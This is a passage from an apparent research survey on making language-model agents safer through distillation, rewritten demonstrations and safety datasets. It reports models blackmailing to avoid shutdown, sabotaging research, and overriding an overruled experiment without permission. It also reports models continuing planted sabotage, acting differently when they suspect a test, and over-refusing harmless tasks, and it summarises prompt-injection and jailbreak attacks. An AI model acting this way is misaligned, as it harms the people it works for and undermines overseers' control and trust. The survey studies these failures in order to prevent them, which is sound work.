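A small network may be unable to carry out the teacher's procedure. Both the trend with size and the way the students fail fit this explanation. After training on long solutions, a 3-billion-parameter student could repeat the same thoughts without stopping. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes similar loops in small search agents after ordinary SFT. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra training in mathematics, had a much smaller gap on long solutions than the general model of the same size.

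An unfamiliar style could also do harm. Li, Yue and colleagues found that the tokens whose rank in the student's predictions changed most during training were mainly words like "wait", "But" and "Let". This shows that training changed the student's style, but not that the new style hurt its accuracy.

An exchange between two models of similar size is better evidence. Lee and colleagues, who train models on the models' own safe replies, also had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B write safety data for each other. The Qwen model's average on reasoning tests fell by 22.6 points, from about 65% to 42%. This was below the 54% that its teacher, the DeepSeek model, scores on the same tests. The teacher was also slightly smaller than the student, so learning from a larger model cannot explain the loss.

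A demonstration can also depend on knowledge the student lacks. A strong teacher skips steps it doesn't need, leaving the student with a conclusion it can't derive. The math-trained model's smaller gap fits this explanation well. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers with almost the same accuracy, one trained to be brief. When the brief teacher scored the student's tokens, the student's accuracy fell from 58.96% to 56.88%. Short solutions are therefore not always easier to learn from, because they may leave out steps the student needs.

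### Copying the edit without looking first

The same thing can happen with tool use. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had four teacher models solve the same 8,100 command-line tasks and trained two student models on the successful runs. They scored teachers and students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of harder command-line tasks, and measured how often the teachers had looked at a file or folder before acting on it.

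| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Actions after a relevant look | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The teacher that scored highest on the benchmark produced the weakest students, while the strongest students learned from the lowest-scoring teacher. The larger student had the same problem, so the effect isn't limited to small models. A likely reason is that Claude can often guess what a file contains and edit it straight away, and the student copies these edits without being able to guess the contents.

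Yang and colleagues tested this by masking the loss on turns in which DeepSeek only looked at something. The student still saw the results of those looks during training but was no longer trained to look. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Because the masking also removed about 40% of its training turns, they ran a smaller version that masked the same number of turns in each condition. Masking looks that supported a later action lowered the score to about 17%, while masking other looks lowered it only to 19.7%.

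The researchers then told Claude to inspect the files before changing anything. The share of its actions that followed a relevant inspection rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the 32B student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%. Because the teacher and the tasks stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence that the demonstrations, rather than the teacher's ability, limited the student's performance.

The student's capacity still mattered. Training on DeepSeek's 2,500 *failed* runs brought the 32B student to 16.1%, about as high as training on Claude's 8,100 successful runs did. The same failed runs raised the 8B student only from 2.5% to 3.5%.

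### How "I checked the sender" becomes an empty phrase

A safety edit can similarly leave out how a decision was reached. Suppose the user asks the mailbox agent to send invoices to the company's accountant on request, and in half of the training runs an impostor makes the request. The editor, a strong model, notices when one letter of the address is wrong. It writes a 20-token sentence stating only that it checked the sender and whether the address is genuine, then sends the invoice or withholds it.

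A weak student that can't spot the wrong letter can still learn 19 of the 20 tokens, because they are the same every time. It can only guess the remaining token, the verdict, so its loss there is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the average loss was 2.5 per token before training, the total loss for the sentence falls from 50 to about 0.7, even on held-out runs. The developer sees an excellent loss curve, but the agent sends invoices to half the impostors and tells the user each time that it checked.

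In a dataset made only from failures, every sender would be an impostor. The student could bring the loss to zero by always writing "not genuine", and the loss would not show that it would also refuse the real accountant.

The editor can make the check an actual tool call so that the student doesn't just learn to say it checked. If the edited run looks up the accountant in the contact list, the correct address appears in the context along with the sender's, and the student has to compare two strings rather than notice a problem unprompted. The loss must cover the lookup so that the student learns to make it. After training, the developer can test the agent on pairs of mailboxes that differ only in the sender's address. If the agent reports a check in both and reaches the same verdict, it has learned to report the check without doing it.

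### Safety reasoning that doesn't prevent the unsafe reply

Nobody seems to have run this test on an agent, but experiments with single replies suggest that the worry is realistic. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) had seven reasoning models write safety reasoning and refusals for harmful requests, then trained six student models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the results. The students learned to reason about safety, but in some replies they did so and then complied anyway.

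The unsafe replies also stayed closer to the original student's behavior than the safe ones did. Part of this difference may be automatic, because training on refusals mainly changes how a model refuses. But it still helped Pathmanathan and Huang choose safer replies. They sampled eight replies to each request and kept the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. This cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% in relative terms, with some loss of accuracy on general tests, while choosing a reply at random made almost no difference. The student had apparently kept its old unsafe behavior despite learning the new reasoning.

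Lee and colleagues tested whether the reasoning in their training refusals mattered by removing it. Their safety score averages the rates of harmful replies on three tests with the rate of needless refusals on a fourth, so lower is better. Removing the reasoning raised the score from 29.5% to 44.4% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student but lowered it from 29.6% to 27.0% for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest student. Qwen3-0.6B may have been copying the reasoning without using it, although the two models come from different families and might differ for other reasons.

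A teacher's reasoning can also be bad even when its refusal is good. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines cases where a model wavers in its reasoning before giving a safe reply, for example over whether to play the role a jailbreak demands, and identifies this wavering as a key cause of unsafe replies after training. A weaker student that learns to waver may end up complying where a strong teacher could still refuse. Filtering examples by the final reply alone would keep these cases in the training data.

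### How strong a safety teacher should be

*EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter student on 250 jailbreak prompts. Among reasoning models, smaller teachers produced safer students than larger ones, but a 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak. It sometimes wrote harmful replies, and its data worked badly even after a filter removed those replies. The researchers chose a 14-billion-parameter teacher.

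Pathmanathan and Huang used more teachers, students and training prompts, and found no consistent relation between the teacher's size and the student's safety. But weak teachers clearly lowered students' scores on general tests. Qwen2.5-14B lost 48% to 57% of its score after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on examples that each explain how a successful jailbreak disguises its purpose and end with a refusal. Explanations written by stronger teachers reduced successful attacks far more than the student's own explanations did. Perhaps a student of this size can learn to see through disguises from examples but can't yet do it well enough to teach itself.

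### Easier targets, a closer teacher or the student's own words

Li, Yue and colleagues address the learnability gap with *Mix Distillation*, which makes the training set easier on average while keeping the hard examples. The set mixes long solutions with short ones, or a large teacher's solutions with a small teacher's, and the long or large-teacher solutions make up a fifth of it. The table shows average accuracy on the five math benchmarks.

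| Training data | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Long solutions | 40.3 | 32.5 |
| Short solutions | 43.4 | 33.1 |
| One-fifth long, the rest short | 45.9 | 35.1 |
| Large teacher | 39.7 | 32.8 |
| Small teacher | 39.4 | 31.2 |
| One-fifth large teacher, the rest small | 45.8 | 34.7 |

Both students scored higher after training on either mixture than after training on either of its components alone. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the one-fifth share used in the mixtures was the share that scored best on these same benchmarks. The mixture of long and short solutions taught the Qwen student to consider alternatives without rambling. Its answers averaged 1,249 tokens, compared with 3,385 after training on long solutions alone and 576 after training on short ones alone.

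A safety dataset could combine many short corrections, in which the agent ignores an instruction planted in an email and continues its task, with a few full investigations of a suspicious sender. But if the agent learns only the cruder rule of ignoring every request in an email, it will be useless to a user who wants it to act on an emailed request to send invoices to the accountant.

Choosing a closer teacher is hard because neither size nor model family determines how close a teacher is to the student. Lee and colleagues tried larger teachers from the student's own family and found no reliable improvement in the balance between safety and reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the most useful teacher was a very large model that showed its intermediate steps. Prompting a strong editor to look before it acts may therefore help more than replacing it with a weaker one.

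The most direct way to avoid a mismatch in style is to train the student on data it wrote itself. Qwen3-1.7B assigned its own safety data an average log-probability of about −0.44 per token, compared with −1.99 for STAR-1, a dataset written by a larger teacher. Training on its own data lowered its safety score, where lower is safer, from 35.3% to 17.4% and left its reasoning almost unchanged. Teacher data can still produce a safer student. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek student scored 13.6% after training on STAR-1 and 19.1% after training on its own data, but its own data preserved more of its reasoning.

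Some methods don't make the student copy the teacher. *MENTOR* (2025), which trains small models to use tools, scores the student's attempts against the teacher's runs. It also rewards correct answers and valid tool calls, so the student gets no reward for resembling the teacher if it gets the task wrong.

Lee and colleagues point out that their method assumes the student already knows how to recognize harm, and they tested it only on single replies. A paraphrase can't add knowledge the student lacks. If the mailbox agent can't tell an impostor from the accountant, rewriting the correction in the agent's own style will only make the wording easier to learn, without teaching the agent to spot the impostor. The developer would have to supply the missing information through a tool, such as the contact lookup, or use a more capable agent.

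## Safety results from fine-tuning on rewritten demonstrations

Nearly all the agent results so far measure competence or cover only single replies. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude models write and rewrite safe responses, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those responses, and then tested whether it behaved safely when acting on its own in scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior.

### Declining a honeypot, with and without reasons

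A *honeypot evaluation* gives an agent an opportunity to misbehave and records whether the agent takes it. Kutasov and colleagues used three. In the best known, the agent reads a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. The agent can blackmail Kyle to stop the wipe, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. The other two scenarios offer chances to sabotage research and to frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over all three scenarios.

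Kutasov and colleagues blame gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that in unfamiliar agentic scenarios the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Consistent with this explanation, Sonnet 4 misbehaved less in a research sabotage scenario when its name in the prompt was Claude than when it was something else.

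The researchers first tried training on situations very similar to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of new honeypots, the model responded to them, and a language model judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%.

The researchers then sampled new responses with the hidden-prompt method described earlier. They tried seven hidden instructions on themes like honesty and deference to humans. In the best one, which combined several themes, they told the model to admit uncertainty, work openly within the rules, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to humans.

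| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots declined without a hidden instruction | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots declined under the best hidden instruction | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant declined the honeypot in every transcript, with or without the hidden instruction, but its reasoning differed. In a published example without the instruction, an agent that assesses damaged ships could sabotage a rival system. It discusses the threat to its goals at length but rules out sabotage in a couple of sentences. In an example with the instruction, the agent lists its obligations, refuses to falsify performance data, and plans to object openly that its managers are judging it unfairly. The results were similar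 when each dataset contained exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The 3% figure may be slightly optimistic, since the researchers picked the best instruction using the same tests.

A simpler reason the first dataset had so little effect may also be that most of its transcripts showed the model doing what it already did. If the model declined the training honeypots as often as the test ones, 78% of the time, the distance to its own safe responses under Lee and colleagues' formula for safe replies would be only $-\log 0.78 \approx 0.25$.

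### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In each example in the smallest dataset in the table, a *user* asks Claude for advice about a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The dataset contains no honeypots and no autonomous actions. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defenses that can act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to make human approval faster.

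Kutasov and colleagues produced the examples in four main steps:

1. Claude takes a section of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and invents a scenario that tests it.
2. Claude writes the user's message and then revises it.
3. Claude answers under a hidden instruction.
4. Claude rereads the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer.

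The misalignment rate was 2% when the user's message was not revised, which is within the margin of error of the full method's rate. It was 19% without the final rewriting step.

The 19% result is the study's best evidence that rewriting itself matters, because both sets of answers came from the same pipeline and only the final edit was missing from one. It also shows that a hidden instruction isn't always enough, since the unedited answers already came from a model that had one. But the edit could have changed the reasons, tone and advice together, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them made the difference.

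The result is surprising given the theory of covariate shift, in which the bounds for plain imitation depend on how well the demonstrations cover the states the agent visits. A chat about a power grid covers none of the states in the blackmail scenario, so the model must have carried something over from giving advice to acting. In a published transcript of the blackmail test after this training, the model considers five options, rejects blackmail as a violation of its values, and accepts the shutdown.

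Fine-tuning on rewritten demonstrations probably works best when the agent can recognize that an option is wrong. An agent in the blackmail scenario can recognize blackmail, but a mailbox agent that forwards an invoice may not have detected that the instruction came from a stranger, and better ethical reasoning wouldn't necessarily help it do so.

### Lower scores on familiar tests

Training on honeypots can lower the score on honeypots without making the model much safer elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehavior. Training on the synthetic honeypots did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on difficult advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behavior.

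Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between experimental models.

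Training on thousands of invented honeypots could also teach a model to recognize the test, which would lower the measured rate of misbehavior without changing what the agent does in a real company. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the original study of the blackmail scenario, the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real. The advice dataset carries less of this risk because nothing in it resembles the test.

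A perfect score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will act in new scenarios. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero, the best possible result, on the blackmail test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested later models as research agents at an AI lab, where they had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.7 in 2. The Claude models told the team each time, so this is milder than blackmail or secret sabotage. The researchers developed the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5, so these rates don't show how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use.

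### The student's own model as editor

In the advice dataset, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers, rewrote them, and was then trained on them. The rewritten text may therefore have been close to what the model would have written anyway. The likelihood measures described earlier could be used to check this. A human editor or a model from another family might get worse results with the same instructions.

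In the honeypot datasets, transcripts sampled without a hidden instruction worked worse than those sampled with one. They were closer to the student's own behavior, but they also contained weaker reasoning. No experiment in the study varied closeness to the student while keeping the content the same, so the results don't show whether the more off-policy data worked better because it was off-policy or because its reasoning was stronger.

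A cleaner test would start with one set of decisions and reasons. One group would train on them in the student's own words, and a second would train on them in the words of an unrelated model, with the same number of tokens and the same filter. A third group would train on fresh samples from the current student. If the first two groups behaved equally well in new scenarios, the source of the text would matter less than its content.

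### Demonstrations that fit more than one motive

One reason to include explanations is that an action can fit several motives. An agent that declines to sabotage a rival might object to deception or just expect to get caught. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show how much this ambiguity can matter. Before fine-tuning, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different sets of synthetic documents about how the model is meant to behave. Both sets gave reasons for preferring certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set appealed to affordability and the other to American values.

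Both copies were then trained on the same chats about cheese. The first came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the chats were identical, the documents must have affected what the models learned from the chats.

The method also reduced misbehavior in an agent test based on the blackmail study. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations, while the test put the model in charge of company email and let it discover that it might be replaced.

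| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

More demonstrations could partly replace the documents. Without the documents, Qwen3-32B reached a rate near zero when trained on up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning. Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared documents that stated only rules with documents that explained the values behind them. Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety rules to justify harm in 20% of cases with the rules alone and 2% with explanations. Adding more detailed rules instead of explanations, at the same total length, lowered the rate only to 12%.

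Kutasov and colleagues got a similar benefit from documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. A large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of them targeted blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories about emotionally healthy AI characters reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the characters' emotional health mattered or any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

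### A few opposing examples

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main agent result of Li, Wichers and colleagues but found it fragile. Training Qwen2.5-32B on documents and then demonstrations reduced misalignment to 6%, but misalignment rose to 31% when 2% of the demonstrations, about 200 out of 10,000, were replaced with responses that went against the intended behavior. Without the documents, the same change raised misalignment from 44% to 65%, close to the untrained model's 67%. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive to the change.

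This result is a warning about careless editing, because a 2% error rate had more than ten times the effect it would have had if SFT had copied the errors in proportion. However, the opposing responses were deliberate reversals, and an editor's ordinary mistakes would probably be less consistent and do less damage.

The cheese result was also unreliable. Baines and colleagues tested both sets of values on six models, looking for an effect that appeared only when documents and demonstrations were combined. They found a clear effect in 6 of the 12 cases.

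In another experiment, models assigned trading ships to routes either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. One model read documents about the charter and trained on 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same answer. When the rules later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored the cheapest crew lowered this to 13%, but in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking a trained agent about its principles is therefore a less reliable test than observing its actions.

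The researchers tested rules that appeared in the charter documents but never in the demonstrations. Two models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, but followed the other two only 53% and 37% of the time. Without the charter documents, the figures were 19% and 26%. Similarly, a mailbox agent could learn to ignore planted instructions in emails but still obey them in attachments, even if it had read a policy that covers both. Most of these experiments used one training run per condition, and each test required only a single decision.

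### Refusals written by another model

Work outside Anthropic shows that training data need not come from a closely related model. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 18,749 examples to teach agents which requests to refuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals to harmful requests, and Mistral Large carried out harmless ones with simulated tools. Other harmless examples came from two public datasets.

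Three student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were tested on AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. Each table cell shows the result before and after training.

| Student | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0% / 79.5% | 0% / 2.8% | 69.1% / 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% / 85.8% | 0% / 5.7% | 53.4% / 64.2% |
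| Functionary-Small | 52.8% / 88.6% | 0.6% / 12.5% | 45.9% / 53.5% |

The Qwen student's score on harmless tasks fell to about 35% when the training data left out the harmless examples written for the dataset. Without the harmful requests and their refusals, the student lost most of the caution it had gained from fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that a student can learn to refuse from another model's text, but refusal is an easy case for off-policy data. The request comes from the user, so the prefix can be of the same kind in training and in use, before the student has made any mistakes. The danger in the mailbox, by contrast, appears only after the agent has read several messages. AgentAlign also seems to have mainly changed whether the student starts a harmful task. The Ministral student still scored 50.8% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 67.4% across all harmful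 tasks before training.

### Safe runs and lost usefulness

Two other datasets include risks within the runs themselves. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, starts with harmless tool-use runs and inserts risks into requests, tool descriptions, tool calls or results. A language model then writes the safe response, which should complete the harmless part of the task where possible. A small safety model filters the 32,787 finished runs, leaving 28,705.

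The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on these runs and 50,000 harmless ones from public datasets. They tested it on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a more dynamic benchmark of planted instructions. The task completion figures in the table are from runs without an attack.

| Training | AgentDojo attacks succeed | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeed | AgentDyn tasks completed |
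|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 77.2% | 12.1% | 49.4% |
| Harmless runs only | 4.8% | 36.1% | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Unfiltered safe runs added | 0.5% | 38.5% | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Filtered safe runs added | 0.7% | 42.5% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

Training on harmless runs alone more than halved the success rate of AgentDojo attacks, though none of those runs taught safety. It also more than halved the share of tasks the agent completed, so the agent probably obeyed fewer attackers partly because it got less done overall. Adding the safe runs lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo much further without reducing task completion again, which suggests that they did teach some resistance. On AgentDyn, the agent finished only 6.1% of tasks, so a low attack success rate there is weak evidence of resistance.

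A developer could easily miss this loss, because the model trained on the filtered runs improved from 76.0% to 81.1% on a separate test of function calling. The check on the safe runs, which removed about one run in eight, lowered the harm score on AgentHarm from 31.9% to 20.3%.

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) kept more of the agent's usefulness in *Beyond Task Completion*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that reads screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. Their data contain 2,199 ordinary runs, 460 runs that avoid a hazard such as a phishing page and still finish the task, and 81 refusals. They measured ordinary competence on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and attack avoidance on OS-BLIND, where harmless instructions lead into risky situations. They trained each version in the table for the same number of steps.

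| Training data | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary runs and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary runs and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary runs and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The runs that avoid a hazard are the closest match to the edited mailbox run, but they raised attack avoidance by only about 6 points. The 81 refusals accounted for nearly all the improvement. OS-BLIND credits any run that avoids the harm, even if the agent refuses or fails, so it doesn't measure how often the agent continued safely. When Kang and colleagues replaced the runs that avoid a hazard with extra refusals, though, the agent's completion rate on OSWorld fell by 6.5 points.

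### Whether the gains survive later reinforcement learning

Developers often run RL after supervised training, which could undo what the demonstrations taught. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model. One had only general SFT. The other three first trained on documents about the constitution. After that, one had the same general SFT, one trained on high-quality harmlessness data, and one trained on answers to questions about the model's values. All four then went through RL in environments that targeted harmlessness.

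The versions that started out more aligned stayed more aligned throughout harmlessness RL, both on the honeypots and in the automated audit. This is encouraging, but harmlessness RL rewards the same kind of behavior the earlier training taught. All three improved versions were also trained on the documents, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of rewritten chat data.

After SFT, Kang and colleagues trained their agent with RL that rewarded only task completion. Its OSWorld score rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, while its attack avoidance fell slightly, from 66.3% to 64.3%. The effect of a small safety dataset therefore lasted through at least a short period of training for a different goal.

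Other safety gains may be less durable. In the ship experiment, Baines and colleagues replaced SFT with RL on tasks where both rules gave the same answer. For a model that answered without reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points with SFT but only 8 with RL. RL that rewards bad behavior would be an even harder test, and Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

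## Safe behavior that disappears in long free-running episodes

Many of the safety tests so far end after a single decision, and an agent that passes them could still do something unsafe ten turns into an episode. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 released models as agents in simulated workplaces for an average of 14.7 turns. A second model played the user and adapted each request to the agent's last reply. This user might ask for a summary of an internal sales report, then for customer records, and then claim that a manager has approved sending the records outside the company.

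Asif and colleagues plotted the turn on which each of 16 unsafe episodes went wrong. None did so in the first four turns, 3 had by turn 5, 8 by turn 11, and all 16 by turn 19. If failure were equally likely on each of the 19 turns, the chance that none would fail in the first four would be only about 2%. But 14 of the 22 kinds of attack unfold in stages and only 3 can consist of a single move, so in many episodes there may have been nothing dangerous to refuse early on.

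Those 16 episodes may also be unusual. The table shows how often attacks led to an unsafe act when episodes could last one turn, four turns or their full length. The last two columns show how often the agent refused at first, and how many of those refusals were later followed by an unsafe act.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | Full length | Refused at first | Refusals that gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
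| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 2% | 81% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 4% | 76% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 2% | 7% | 74% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 22% | 57% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 41% | 36% | 47% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 58% | 20% | 60% |

GPT-4o reached half of its full unsafe rate within four turns, perhaps because the simulated user gets to the point sooner in a short episode. The strongest models mostly kept refusing, but their exact figures need some caution. GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly abandoned a refusal by the end of 4% of attacks, but only 2% of attacks ended unsafely at all, so the two figures can't both describe the same runs.

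The user's persistence causes some of the late failures. When the simulated user couldn't see the agent's replies, GPT-4o's unsafe rate fell from 22% to 11%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 4% to 1%. Asif and colleagues only tested existing models, so their results don't show that training on demonstrations caused the late failures.

### Four causes and how to tell them apart

Suppose the mailbox agent, after training on edited runs, ignores planted instructions early in an episode but obeys one on turn 11. There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

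| Cause | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The agent's own errors compound | It is safe after a clean history but unsafe after an equally long one that contains its own slip |
| The training data lacked the situation | It fails even when the situation comes up on the first turn, and adding examples of the situation removes the failure |
| Clean-looking data carried an unsafe tendency | Data with equally harmless actions but a different origin produces a safer agent |
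| The agent behaves differently when it suspects a test | With the history held fixed, its behavior changes when the developer adds, removes or suppresses signs of a test |

Comparing the agent's behavior after a demonstration history and after its own history is a good start, but it can't separate the first two causes, because the agent's own history may contain a slip or may just be unfamiliar. The developer therefore needs three histories of equal length that end with the same planted instruction. One comes from a demonstration, one from a run in which the agent slipped, and one from a run in which it didn't. If the agent is unsafe only after the history with the slip, its errors are compounding. If it is unsafe after both of its own histories but not after the demonstration, the training data probably lacked histories like these. If it is unsafe after all three, the history isn't the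 problem, and the developer has to vary the planted instruction, the training data or the signs that the episode is a test.

The software around the model must also stay the same. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can read at once and the information a system keeps between steps can vary independently. If the software trimmed the user's instructions from the context at turn 10, that alone would explain the failure at turn 11.

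### Histories that pull an agent off course

Experiments show that errors can compound whether a model made them itself or researchers planted them in its history. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models ran a fictional investment fund. The system prompt set the goal of maximizing profit, but later messages urged the models to favor companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini abandoned the profit goal. The researchers then gave the other models GPT-4o-mini's record to continue for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning drifted too, although neither had drifted on its own. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the profit goal.

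Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions and left the history in place. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch. Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. The earlier steps were correct when the models took them, so the test shows that a model's own history can influence its later actions, but not whether its own mistakes would do the same.

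The drift score can also make old errors look like new ones. It measures the share of the fund held in the wrong stocks, so an agent that invests all its new money correctly but never sells its old holdings still appears to drift. Several models did this in one version of the test. Menon and colleagues count it as drift because the prompt told the models to use the whole budget, but keeping old holdings is different from making a new bad purchase every turn.

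*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares free-running and planted behavior in the same models. AISI placed four Claude models in 297 scenarios as research agents and found no sabotage when they started fresh. When the models had to continue records in which another model had begun to sabotage the work, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. A bad history can therefore cause unsafe behavior that the model doesn't start by itself. For errors to compound in deployment, the agent would also have to take the first bad step, which these models didn't do in the tests.

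A failure recorded late may have begun much earlier. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, ran models trained to resist prompt injection on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo. One defense made Mistral-7B refuse to use its tools on the first step of 46.4% of tasks, before it had read any outside content. The share of tasks that ran out of steps rose from 49.5% to 99.0%. A developer who looked only at where the runs ended would have placed the failure at step 10. But an early failure doesn't always prevent an agent from finishing the task. A Llama model with a different defense failed on the first step in 77% of tasks but still completed 80% of them. The failures in this study were failures to do the work rather than harmful actions, but developers can also look for the first step that went wrong in unsafe runs.

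### Situations the training data left out

A model can also be unsafe from the start in a setting that a test didn't include. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same harmful requests in chat and with tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of them in chat, 39.5% when it could see the tools but had to answer in words, and 9.6% when told to act. Gemma-4-12B had the smallest drop from chat to action, at 15.5 points. Telling a model that it was an agent, without showing it any tools, made little difference.

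The models still recognized harm when they had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues could tell from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, but the model needed a stronger signal of harm before it refused than it did without tools. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' explanation that safety training made up almost entirely of chats doesn't cover agents. However, Rodríguez and colleagues didn't vary the training data, so their experiment can't confirm that explanation.

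*HazardArena* (2026) does vary the data, using demonstrations for a real robot. Fine-tuning only on safe tasks taught the robot skills but not when to refuse. It completed 39.6% of matched hazardous instructions, almost as many as the 46.0% of safe ones. With refusals added to the training data, it completed 0.4% of the hazardous instructions and 47.4% of the safe ones.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* found that safety training for a single agent carried over much better to new tools than to a new kind of attack. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on that reads the history before each action and steers the model toward stopping when the history adds up to something harmful. The training examples were file-management tasks in which a user splits a harmful request across several turns. For Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate of such attacks fell from 59.0% to 6.1%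 with tools absent from the training data. On AgentDojo, where the danger comes from planted instructions, the attack success rate fell only from 20.7% to 13.1%.

### Clean trajectories with an unsafe origin

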